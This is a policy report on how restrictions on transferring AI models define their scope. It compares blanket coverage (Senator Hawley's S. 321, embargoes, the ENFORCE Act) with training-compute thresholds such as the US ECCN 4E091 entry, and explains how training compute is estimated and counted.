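# Defining which AI models a transfer restriction covers: all models, or those above a compute or capability threshold

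## What a restriction on moving AI models has to define

A model-transfer restriction is a legal rule that forbids transferring a trained AI model, or access to it, to certain places or people, or requires a licence to do so. Such rules are part of export control, the body of law states use to limit the movement of weapons, goods with both civilian and military uses, and technical knowledge. For years, export controls on AI dealt mostly with hardware. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, found that US controls had concentrated on the chips and other equipment that run AI software, and that the few controls on the software itself were narrow. Since January 2025, governments have also tried to restrict the models, and most of the evidence on how they write such rules comes from three cases.

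- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, introduced a licence requirement for sending certain advanced models abroad; the department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text was still in the regulations in July 2026, as the National Law Review pointed out.
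- June 2026: On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a US AI company, to bar all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5; it eased the order on 26 June and ended it on 30 June, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes.
- October 2026: On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding advanced AI models to the country's catalogue of export-controlled technologies; the proposal was still a draft on 17 November, the date of Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary by a Beijing law firm, but a duty to register such exports in advance took effect on the day of the announcement.

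### Weights, open models and closed models

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Its designers choose the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, but the model produces only meaningless output until it is trained. During training, the program processes large amounts of data while an algorithm gradually adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it, called the model weights, to improve its output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it.

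The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for applying its rule to model weights. Developers often publish their architectures, and a competent rival can work out many of the unpublished ones. The weights of an advanced model are much harder to reproduce, because producing them takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Once they exist, however, a thief can copy them and send them anywhere in an instant, so a single leak could be permanent. Anyone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that a developer builds in, such as refusals to help with biological weapons.

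Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private. People use a closed model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model on somebody else's computers and receive the answers. The leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading US models mostly closed. This difference matters a good deal for enforcement because a developer can cut off an API customer but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that a developer who releases the weights may still withhold the training data or attach conditions to the weights' use.

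### What counts as a transfer

A government can treat at least three acts as moving a model. The plainest is handing over the weights, either to one foreign customer or to everyone through a public download. Hosting the model on servers abroad also sends the weights across a border, but the developer may keep control of them, and customers there see only the model's answers. API access from abroad moves no weights, since customers send questions to the model where it is and get answers back.

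The 2025 US rule depended on where the weights were physically located. Sending them to a foreign data centre was an export, even if the developer owned the data centre, but the Bureau of Industry and Security placed no new restrictions on use through apps and APIs. It reasoned that this would let foreigners benefit from advanced models without putting the weights at risk. China's draft makes a similar distinction. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that deploying a covered model overseas would count as a technology export, although a Chinese provider using its own overseas infrastructure could qualify for an automatic licence. The Chinese commerce ministry says the restrictions would not cover access to certain AI services through APIs, websites and mobile apps. According to its subtitle, the commentary by Jincheng Tongda & Neal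 reaches four legal conclusions for four ways of taking one AI model abroad.

The order of June 2026, by contrast, restricted access itself. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a ban on use by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers to comply, presumably because an AI provider does not ordinarily know its users' citizenship.

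US law had terms for these acts before the models existed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, or the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory in California that shows controlled design files to an engineer from India has therefore exported them to India. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains that the rule does not apply if the engineer is a lawful permanent resident of the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, or a release to a foreign national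 outside the United States. An in-country transfer is a handover within a single foreign country.

API access fits these definitions badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) describes a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of either. Someone who types a question into a chatbot ordinarily sees neither the weights nor the code. Legal analysts at Just Security wrote that no export control had applied to access to the two Anthropic models before June 2026, and called the breadth of the order unprecedented. The department never published the order, so its legal theory is hard to check, but the National Law Review says the order reportedly relied on powers over military-intelligence uses. The follow-up letter of 26 June nevertheless used the traditional terms "export, reexport, or in-country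 transfer (including deemed exports and reexports)", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Licences

Most of these restrictions require a licence rather than banning transfers outright. The exporter must ask the government for permission before the transfer, and officials may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The effect depends on how officials review applications. For the model weights covered by its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a presumption of approval for the United States and 18 allies and partners, and a presumption of denial for everywhere else. For exporters facing a presumption of denial, the licence requirement was close to a ban.

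China's catalogue distinguishes prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, from restricted ones, which need an export licence. Of the 23 AI technologies in the draft, six would be prohibited and 17 restricted. The registration duty already in force is lighter and requires exporters to report a planned transfer before making it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to confuse this duty with a licence requirement, since the ministries have not yet adopted the draft list.

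A government can also impose a licence requirement on a single company. In the United States, the Commerce Department usually does this by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The department does not publish these letters, so the public may learn of one only if the company discloses it or a journalist obtains it.

### The choices in every restriction

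Put together, these definitions leave the drafters of a restriction with five things to settle.

- The object: a rule may cover weights alone or also the knowledge needed to produce and run them. China's draft would add source code, architecture designs and methods of training, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
- The act: handing over weights, hosting them abroad, giving access through an API, or some combination.
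- The destination or recipient: a country, a company or a person's nationality may decide the matter. The 2025 US rule looked at where a company's ultimate parent had its headquarters as well as where the weights were going.
- The models: the part of the rule that identifies them is its scope clause.
- The exceptions: transfers of covered models that may go ahead without an individual licence, usually on conditions.

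A rule may cover a model but hardly hinder its developer if a broad exception allows most transfers. Under the 2025 US rule, a company headquartered in the United States could place covered weights in its own data centres in most of the world without a licence, provided it met certain security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted US companies from needing a deemed-export licence for their foreign employees. The first Anthropic letter, by contrast, barred such employees from access, and they regained access to Mythos 5 only under the letter of 26 June.

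Exceptions and limits on scope are also easy to confuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the 2025 rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), listed open-weight models among the "exceptions". The regulation itself left them out of ECCN 4E091, the new entry for model weights on the US list of controlled items. This is a stronger form of relief, because a company that relies on an exception has to meet its conditions, while the developer of a model outside the entry has no obligations under it.

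Drafters have four main ways to write the scope clause. Blanket scope covers every AI model, whatever its size or ability. A compute threshold covers a model if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, reaches a set figure. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the 2025 US rule set the figure at 10^26. A capability threshold covers a model if its measured or described ability reaches a set level, such as a place among the world's ten best. Fourth, the government can name the models, as the Commerce Department did in its letters to Anthropic. Drafters can also combine these tests, as the Chinese ministries did in October 2026.

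A headline such as "China restricts exports of AI models" could describe rules of very different scope. A blanket rule would cover everything from the largest chatbot to a small program that translates menus, along with the many variants that outside developers have built from Chinese models. A rule whose only test was a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered no released Chinese model on 20 October 2026. The largest had used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the training of AI models. The estimates cover only released models, so a larger one could have been in training at the time. But the Chinese draft also has a size test of two trillion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), and by Epoch AI's count four Chinese models since mid-2024 had passed it.

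## Restrictions that cover every AI model

A restriction with blanket scope applies to every AI model. The exporter does not have to count the operations used in training or run tests, and officials do not have to keep a list of covered models. Neither the US nor the Chinese government wrote its restrictions this way in 2025 and 2026, but a US senator introduced a bill with blanket scope in January 2025. A general trade embargo has much the same effect without mentioning AI.

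### Where the category ends

A large chatbot clearly runs on an AI model, but smaller programs are harder to classify, and existing definitions give little help. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many of those 43 described a model only by its relation to a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system adds other components, such as an interface through which people enter questions and receive answers. They developed this proposal for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, so it does not settle how to classify older methods.

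The European Union has tried harder than most to define what counts as AI. Its AI Act applies to "AI systems", which it defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) apply this definition to examples. The Act is not an export law, but anyone drafting a blanket export rule would face the same borderline cases.

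- **A linear regression** fits a straight line to data, for example to predict the price of a house from its floor area. Like a chatbot, it consists of numbers that a computer calculated from data, but in this example there are only two of them. The Commission leaves out systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and it mentions linear regression in that context. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the example of a telecommunications program that allocates bandwidth. It is less clear what happens when a bank uses the same method to score loan applicants.
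- **A spam filter** is an AI system, according to the Commission, if it learned to recognise spam from emails that people had labelled. A filter that merely blocks messages containing words on a handwritten list would probably fall outside, because the Act is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people.
- **A chess engine** can go either way. The guidelines exclude chess programs based solely on minimax, as the National Law Review explains. Minimax is a method that looks ahead through possible moves and assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply. An engine that learned to judge positions from data would count as AI for the same reason as the spam filter, even if it played no better.
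- **An adapter** is a small file of extra weights that someone trains to change the behaviour of a large model, for example to improve its legal German. It contains trained parameters, but it does nothing until somebody loads it into the large model. A rule limited to complete models would arguably miss it, and a company could then send the adapter to a customer who already had the rest.
- **A checkpoint** is a copy of the weights that developers save during training, so that they can resume after a crash. It has parameters and an architecture, so it looks like a model on the definition that Sun and colleagues propose. Yet an early checkpoint may produce little but gibberish. Under a blanket rule with no exception, storing a backup of it in a foreign data centre could be an illegal export.

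The Commission's guidelines on what counts as AI have drawn criticism. Commenting on a draft, Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind which examples fall inside and outside the definition. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, objects that the guidelines exclude some programs for their limited performance, even though the Commission concedes that they technically use machine learning. Because the Commission used performance to decide what counts as AI, that question may be no simpler than asking how capable a system is.

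The EU's AI Act can work even if its definition of AI is somewhat vague in borderline cases. Conventus Law's *EU*, a commentary from the law firm Linklaters, notes that the Act's main obligations apply to narrow categories, such as prohibited and high-risk systems, and that the technology in those categories will often clearly be AI. A blanket transfer ban has no such categories, so it applies in full to any exporter whose technology meets the general definition.

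### Senator Hawley's bill

A law can avoid these borderline disputes by defining AI so broadly that the definition excludes almost nothing, as S. 321, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, does. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the bill on 29 January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones. In remarks quoted in McGuireWoods' *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI*, he said that he wanted to cut China off from American ingenuity and that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would ultimately be used against the United States.

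The bill starts from a definition of AI in a 2019 defence law and adds a long list of systems, including those that learn from data and those derived from statistics. The list ends with any other automated "system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, aid decisions, collect data or interact with people. On a plain reading, this includes the linear regression, both kinds of chess engine, and a spreadsheet that adds up a household's bills.

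The trade ban is even broader because it applies to any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. This covers the adapter and the checkpoint. The bill's list of technologies also includes chips, hard drives and operating systems designed or supplied to run AI.

S. 321 would prohibit three kinds of activity.

- Trade: starting 180 days after enactment, nobody could import AI technology developed in China, or export, reexport or transfer such technology to or within China.
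- Research: Americans could not intentionally conduct AI research or development in China, or work on it with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies. They could not send these institutions information about AI research either.
- Investment: after a year, Americans could not knowingly hold a stake in, or lend to, certain Chinese organisations that work on AI. This ban is narrower than the other two, since it applies only to organisations that also support China's military-civil fusion strategy, help develop surveillance or have a part in human rights abuses.

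A company that violated the research ban could face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Both would lose their federal contracts and grants, and they could not receive federal financial assistance for five years. The bill also adds the research offence to the crimes for which the government can deport even permanent residents. Violations of the trade ban would carry the penalties in existing export-control law, so someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*.

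The trade ban has no exceptions. But the clause on civil penalties mentions licences, and the Commerce Department would have had 90 days to write regulations, so officials might have found ways to permit some transfers, though the bill does not specify on what grounds. The bill also cites the wrong section for its definition of AI, which suggests that nobody checked the text carefully.

Gupta and Reddie (2025) make the most detailed criticism in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*. They argue that the definition inadvertently covers all existing software. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, contains code from engineers at Chinese organisations, as does NumPy, a library that researchers use for numerical work. American companies that use these tools would have to show that they were not importing Chinese AI technology, although neither government nor industry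 can reliably trace where the parts of a large program come from. A researcher who posted code online would also be exporting it as soon as a Chinese university downloaded it. Gupta and Reddie also report that 19 percent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author.

They thought Congress was unlikely to pass the bill without heavy changes, and so far they have been right. In July 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), showed no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) listed a referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee and no amendments. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that new majorities take over in January 2027, so S. 321 had a few weeks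 left as of 1 December 2026.

### Embargoes

A government can also restrict every AI model without defining "AI model", by imposing an embargo that blocks nearly all trade with a particular country. The United States requires a licence for most exports of goods, software and technology to Cuba, and it bans most exports of goods, technology and services to Iran. A company that sent model weights to a customer in Tehran would normally break the law whether or not the weights counted as AI. Because the Iranian sanctions cover services, they are also easier to apply to API access, which fits poorly into the usual definitions of an export.

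Under an embargo, people argue instead about the exceptions. Embargoes commonly exempt things like food, medicine and some communications software, and US export rules generally exclude material that is already public. But exporters and officials have decades of experience with these exceptions, none of which depends on a definition of AI.

An embargo only suits a country with which a government is willing to give up almost all trade. The United States trades extensively with China, so a bill aimed at Chinese AI has to separate AI from everything else. S. 321 is meant to do this, but if Gupta and Reddie are right about its definition of AI, it would come close to an embargo on software.

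### Definitions left for later

Congress has also considered leaving the definition to the executive branch. The ENFORCE Act, a House bill from May 2024, would have given the Commerce Department clear authority to require licences for exporting "covered artificial intelligence systems". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) says that the department lacked clear authority over AI systems themselves, and that a leading American company could therefore sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence.

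Under the text of the *ENFORCE Act* (2024) in AGORA, an interim definition would have covered AI systems with certain dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier to build biological weapons, and systems that someone could foreseeably modify to have them. Within 365 days, the Commerce Department would have replaced this with its own definition after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and it would have updated that definition as necessary.

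The bill largely left the final definition to officials, who had to consider technical and non-technical factors, including those that would best promote national security. They could have chosen a compute threshold or a list of names. They could also have covered nearly all AI systems, since the underlying term "artificial intelligence system" included any software implementation of AI and any numerical parameters associated with it.

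Supporters saw no danger in this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* stressed that the bill imposed no new controls itself and only settled that the department's authority extended to model weights. But that also makes the bill's scope hard to predict. Snell & Wilmer's *The ENFORCE Act*, a law firm's analysis, noted that the bill would allow controls without requiring them and would leave their extent to the agency's discretion.

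Cremean argued that even the interim definition could cover face recognition software that shops and airports use, because armies can use it too. The definition also covered systems technically similar to dangerous ones, and she thought this might include models at an early stage of research.

Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3. The bill never became law, and the Commerce Department issued its rule on model weights in January 2025 without it.

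The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced as S. 4456 in April, shows how Congress can delegate more cautiously. The bill restricts chips, using numbers for properties such as processing performance, and would let an official adjust those numbers later. The official would have to wait until two years after the government submitted an AI strategy to Congress, consult the relevant committees, win a majority vote in an interagency panel and ensure that the change did not harm national security. This procedure could be adapted to update a scope clause for AI models. However, the bill does not help decide which models such a clause should cover, because it defines neither "artificial intelligence" nor "AI model" and its numbers apply only to chips.

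Many governments regulate AI models without defining them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals that deal with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The twenty jurisdictions include the European Union, Japan, India and Brazil, but not the United States or China. Fifty-eight percent of the documents do not define general-purpose AI or an equivalent term. The share is higher among binding laws, where 15 of 20 have no definition.

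Schwab and colleagues did not count definitions of AI in general, so some of the 58 percent may well define AI without singling out general-purpose models. Because they also left out defence and national security, the survey is not evidence about how governments write export controls. It does show that domestic regulators can often manage without a definition. Many of the duties in the survey fall on organisations that a regulator already supervised, such as financial firms or online platforms, so the regulator knows whom it is addressing. An export ban does not apply to a known group like this, because anyone with an internet connection can send a model abroad.

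### Arguments for and against blanket scope

The main attraction of restricting every AI model is that regulators and exporters don't have to measure compute or capability. Usually only the developer knows how much computation went into a model, and test results depend on who runs the test and how. An exporter of a large language model needs neither measurement to know that the restriction applies, because the model is plainly AI. Critics can answer that it is still hard to decide what counts as AI. This is true for regressions and chess engines, but probably not very important if the government mainly cares about the largest models, which clearly qualify.

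Developers also cannot avoid a restriction on all models by training a model just below a threshold. If a restriction starts at 10^26 operations, a company can stop training slightly earlier and export the model freely. Even when all models are restricted, a company could instead export an adapter, or the training data and instructions a customer would need to produce the weights itself. S. 321 covers these exports too because it includes everything that could contribute to AI, but as a result it also covers hard drives.

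A third argument for covering every model is that a fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. A restriction on all models avoids this problem, but it will cover a larger share of ordinary trade each year as companies keep adding AI to cars, cameras and accounting software.

The most serious objection to restricting every model is that most of them are harmless. Cremean expected even bills much narrower than S. 321 to burden low-risk commercial products and universities, which might need licences before their foreign students could work with certain models. She recommended restricting the core models on which other applications depend, and perhaps some dangerous uses, while leaving most commercial applications unrestricted.

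Supporters of a blanket rule could reply that the government can make exceptions for harmless models. This would work, but the exceptions need a test of what counts as low risk, so the government would again have to measure computation or ability. A blanket rule with exceptions would still keep an unassessed model in the country until somebody showed that it qualified, whereas a threshold would let it leave. A government that expects dangerous abilities to appear without warning might find this worth the extra administrative work.

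A restriction on every model would also be hard to enforce. Gupta and Reddie describe the teams at the Justice and Commerce Departments that would have to police S. 321 as threadbare, and add that the government lacks people who understand AI. If almost every software company were breaking the law, officials could pursue only a handful of them, and the companies would have to guess which. Even if agencies published guidance on what they intend to ignore, a company facing a possible $100 million fine might not want to rely on it, because guidance is easy to withdraw. A court might also find such a definition too vague for a criminal law.

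How much these objections matter depends on the restriction's purpose. Hawley wanted to separate the American and Chinese AI industries, and stopping harmless models is consistent with that goal. If a government only wants to keep a few dangerous models from certain recipients, a restriction on every model is far broader than necessary, because nearly all the transfers it blocks would have done no harm.

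## Thresholds set by training compute

A compute threshold removes most disputes about what counts as AI, because a linear regression or a spam filter will never come near it. The most detailed example is ECCN 4E091, from the US rule of January 2025.

### The US entry for model weights

The entry covers the parameters of any AI model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". Notes to the entry exclude models with published weights and some others.

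The Bureau of Industry and Security described the boundary inconsistently. In one passage of its explanation, the licence requirement applies to models trained on "more than" 10^26 operations, while a later passage and the entry itself use "10^26 or more". The entry is the binding text. The difference affects only a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, which is very unlikely to be built.

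"Operations" means the mathematical operations used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset, and in any later training, such as fine-tuning on a smaller one. It excludes collecting and curating the data. Developers have to count every step of training "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations".

The bureau used compute as a stand-in for performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the amount of compute, and a consensus that more compute improves performance if the architecture stays the same. Developers also set a "compute budget" before training, so they know early approximately how much compute they will use. The bureau conceded that better measures might become available and promised to consider them.

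The bureau gave two reasons for choosing 10^26 operations. First, companies already stored the weights of smaller models worldwide, and foreign developers offered models of that size too, so restricting them would have achieved little. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models, at around 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to threaten national security. Outsiders could check the first reason against the models on the market in January 2025. The second was a forecast, and the bureau cited no test results to support it in its explanation.

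An executive order of October 2023 had already required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. With 4E091, the bureau used the same threshold for a licence requirement.

US export rules also covered the weights of closed models trained abroad with more than 10^26 operations, if the developer used advanced chips that were subject to those rules. The bureau had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

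### How the entry ended

The government never enforced these requirements. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it.

The repeal took another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau submitted a rule repealing parts of the framework to a White House review office on 26 February 2026, and that the office announced on 13 March that the rule had been withdrawn. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, that the framework was still legally in effect. GAO also found that the department's announced policy of not enforcing the framework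 was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, noting that the government has five years to bring a case under export-control law. A company could have relied on the department's announcement, but a later administration might have taken a different view.

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly restricts foreign companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, formally repealed the 2025 framework and noted that the department had never enforced it. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from the law firm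 Holland & Knight, lists both 4E091 and the provision on foreign-trained models among the parts removed.

4E091 therefore shows how a government can draft a compute threshold, but it offers almost no evidence of how well one works.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word.

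The technical notes to 4E091 derive the formula from the simplest possible network, a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs. Each connection has one weight, which gives N = I × O weights. To process one piece of data, the program multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a total. That makes two operations per weight, or 2N in all. The program then works backwards to calculate how to adjust the weights. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4N, because the program has to calculate the effect of the inputs as well as that of the weights. Each piece of data therefore requires 6N operations, and D pieces require 6ND.

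Take a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and learns from 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

This is about an eighth of the threshold in 4E091. To reach 10^26 operations, the developer would need to train on about 330 trillion tokens, or train a model that used about 420 billion parameters per token.

N should count only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A model might have a trillion parameters in total but use only 50 billion for any one token. Using the total in the formula would give 2.4 × 10^26, which is twenty times too high, and would wrongly place the model above the threshold.

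The other common method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the length of the training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 20,000 of these chips would take about half a year to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their top speed because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum, the same job would take about 15 months.

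The two methods rarely give exactly the same answer. The 6ND formula leaves out some of the computation, in particular comparing each token with the ones before it, which takes a lot of compute in long documents. The hardware method requires a guess about how much of the chips' capacity was used. Heim and Koessler acknowledge there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they think the details are not critical, because the compute used in the largest pre-training runs grows about fourfold every year.

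That answer is good enough for a regulator who only wants to separate very large models from the rest, but less so for an exporter. A company whose model measures 9.5 × 10^25 operations by one method and 1.05 × 10^26 by the other has to know which figure counts before it sends the weights abroad, since a mistake could be a crime.

### Operations that are hard to count

The formula assumes that a developer trains a model once, on a fixed collection of text, which few developers of advanced models still do.

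Many models are trained on synthetic data, meaning text that another AI model has written. This lets developers shift computation from one model to another. A developer could spend 8 × 10^25 operations on a large "teacher" model, have it write millions of worked solutions, and then train a smaller "student" on them, a method called distillation. The student may be much more capable than its own training compute suggests.

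The bureau anticipated this problem and wrote a special rule for cases where more than ten percent of a model's training operations involve unpublished data from a single other model, the teacher. The developer must then add the operations that the teacher used to generate the data. If the teacher's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the teacher's own training compute. If several teachers with unpublished weights together account for more than ten percent, the developer adds the training compute of the largest one.

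Suppose training the student took 3 × 10^25 operations and training the teacher took 8 × 10^25. The student's official total depends heavily on the circumstances.

| Teacher's weights | Synthetic data | Share of the student's training | Total for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | Unpublished | 9 percent | 3 × 10^25 |
| Unpublished | Unpublished | 11 percent | 1.1 × 10^26, plus the cost of writing the data |
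| Published | Unpublished | 11 percent | 3 × 10^25, plus the cost of writing the data |
| Unpublished | Published | 11 percent | 3 × 10^25 |

A small increase in the share of synthetic data takes the student model from less than a third of the threshold to above it, although the model would hardly change. The developer may also be unable to calculate the total compute. If it bought the text from a competitor through an API, it would need to know how much compute went into the competitor's model, which competitors tend to keep secret.

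Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes about 6N. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the attempts, training takes an average of 1.5N operations per generated token, so more than half of the computation goes into generation. A developer could argue that generating the attempts is data collection, which the entry does not count.

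The rule on synthetic data probably closes this gap for developers who use a lot of reinforcement learning. It treats different checkpoints of a model as one model, so the attempts the model generates during reinforcement learning are unpublished data from a single source. Once these attempts account for more than ten percent of the training operations, the developer also has to count the operations used to generate them. Below ten percent, it is less clear whether the developer has to count those operations.

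Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, which would avoid these questions. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that outside developers often fine-tune a model many times, and that fine-tuning adds little to the total. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. This last argument is weaker now, because developers put much more computation into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Unlike Heim and Koessler's proposal, one of the Act's recitals includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the count.

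Failed training runs also make compute harder to count. If a developer abandons a run and starts again with a different design, the abandoned work contributes nothing to the final weights, so it should not count. More often, something goes wrong partway through, and the engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat part of the training. If a run takes 9 × 10^25 operations and repeated work adds 15 percent, the chips perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. The entry covers operations "required" to perform the steps of training, which suggests that the repeated work is exempt, but it does not mention failed runs. A cloud company that simply counted every operation its chips performed would get the higher figure.

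Similarly, developers who run short of memory often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can raise the number of operations per token from 6N to about 8N. A model at 9 × 10^25 operations by the formula would then need 1.2 × 10^26 in practice. The phrase about ignoring "the implementation and hardware limitations" seems to exclude the extra operations, since a developer with more memory would not have needed them.

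Developers save money by training at lower precision, with numbers of 8 bits or fewer instead of 16, because chips can typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. The entry counts an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one, so lower precision makes a given total cheaper to reach. An outsider who assumes the wrong precision could misestimate that total by a factor of two. The bureau could have corrected for this by multiplying the number of operations by their length in bits, as it does when measuring chip performance.

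### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, compute is much easier to measure than most alternatives. Heim and Koessler call it the most suitable metric currently available for deciding which general-purpose models to examine more closely.

Much of the case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws. Researchers have found that as developers increase training compute, a model's prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and more people will rely on it. Scaling laws also make a threshold hard to evade, at least in the short run, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the limit will usually get a weaker model.

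A second advantage is that a developer can estimate training compute before it has a model to test. This allowed the bureau to use the 4E091 threshold in its chip rules. Companies in allied countries that wanted advanced chips under one of the licence exceptions had to certify, among other things, that they would not let companies from most other countries rent enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. A capability threshold probably could not have served this purpose, since no one knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do.

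Outsiders can also check compute without seeing the model, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Under the 2025 rule, cloud companies that helped to train a covered model were supposed to ask the customer whether it intended to export the weights, if the customer was headquartered outside the US and 18 listed allies and partners. But several of the largest AI developers have their own data centres, so no independent cloud company can confirm their figures.

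Finally, compute tracks cost, so anyone who can afford 10^26 operations can probably also afford a compliance department. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, stresses this point. If regulators replaced thresholds with direct tests for dangerous abilities, they would have to test every new model, and the expense could ruin start-ups. Other filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release, when it may be too late.

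Critics question whether compute is a good proxy for risk, though they do not deny that it is convenient. Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, raised this question in 2024 and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked that year whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on the risks it poses.

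Some good examples support critics of compute thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself warned that models trained on biological sequences might help people without expert knowledge build a weapon. These specialised models typically use far less compute than a large chatbot, so 4E091 would not have covered them. Conversely, a developer could use 10^26 operations to train a model with no dangerous capabilities.

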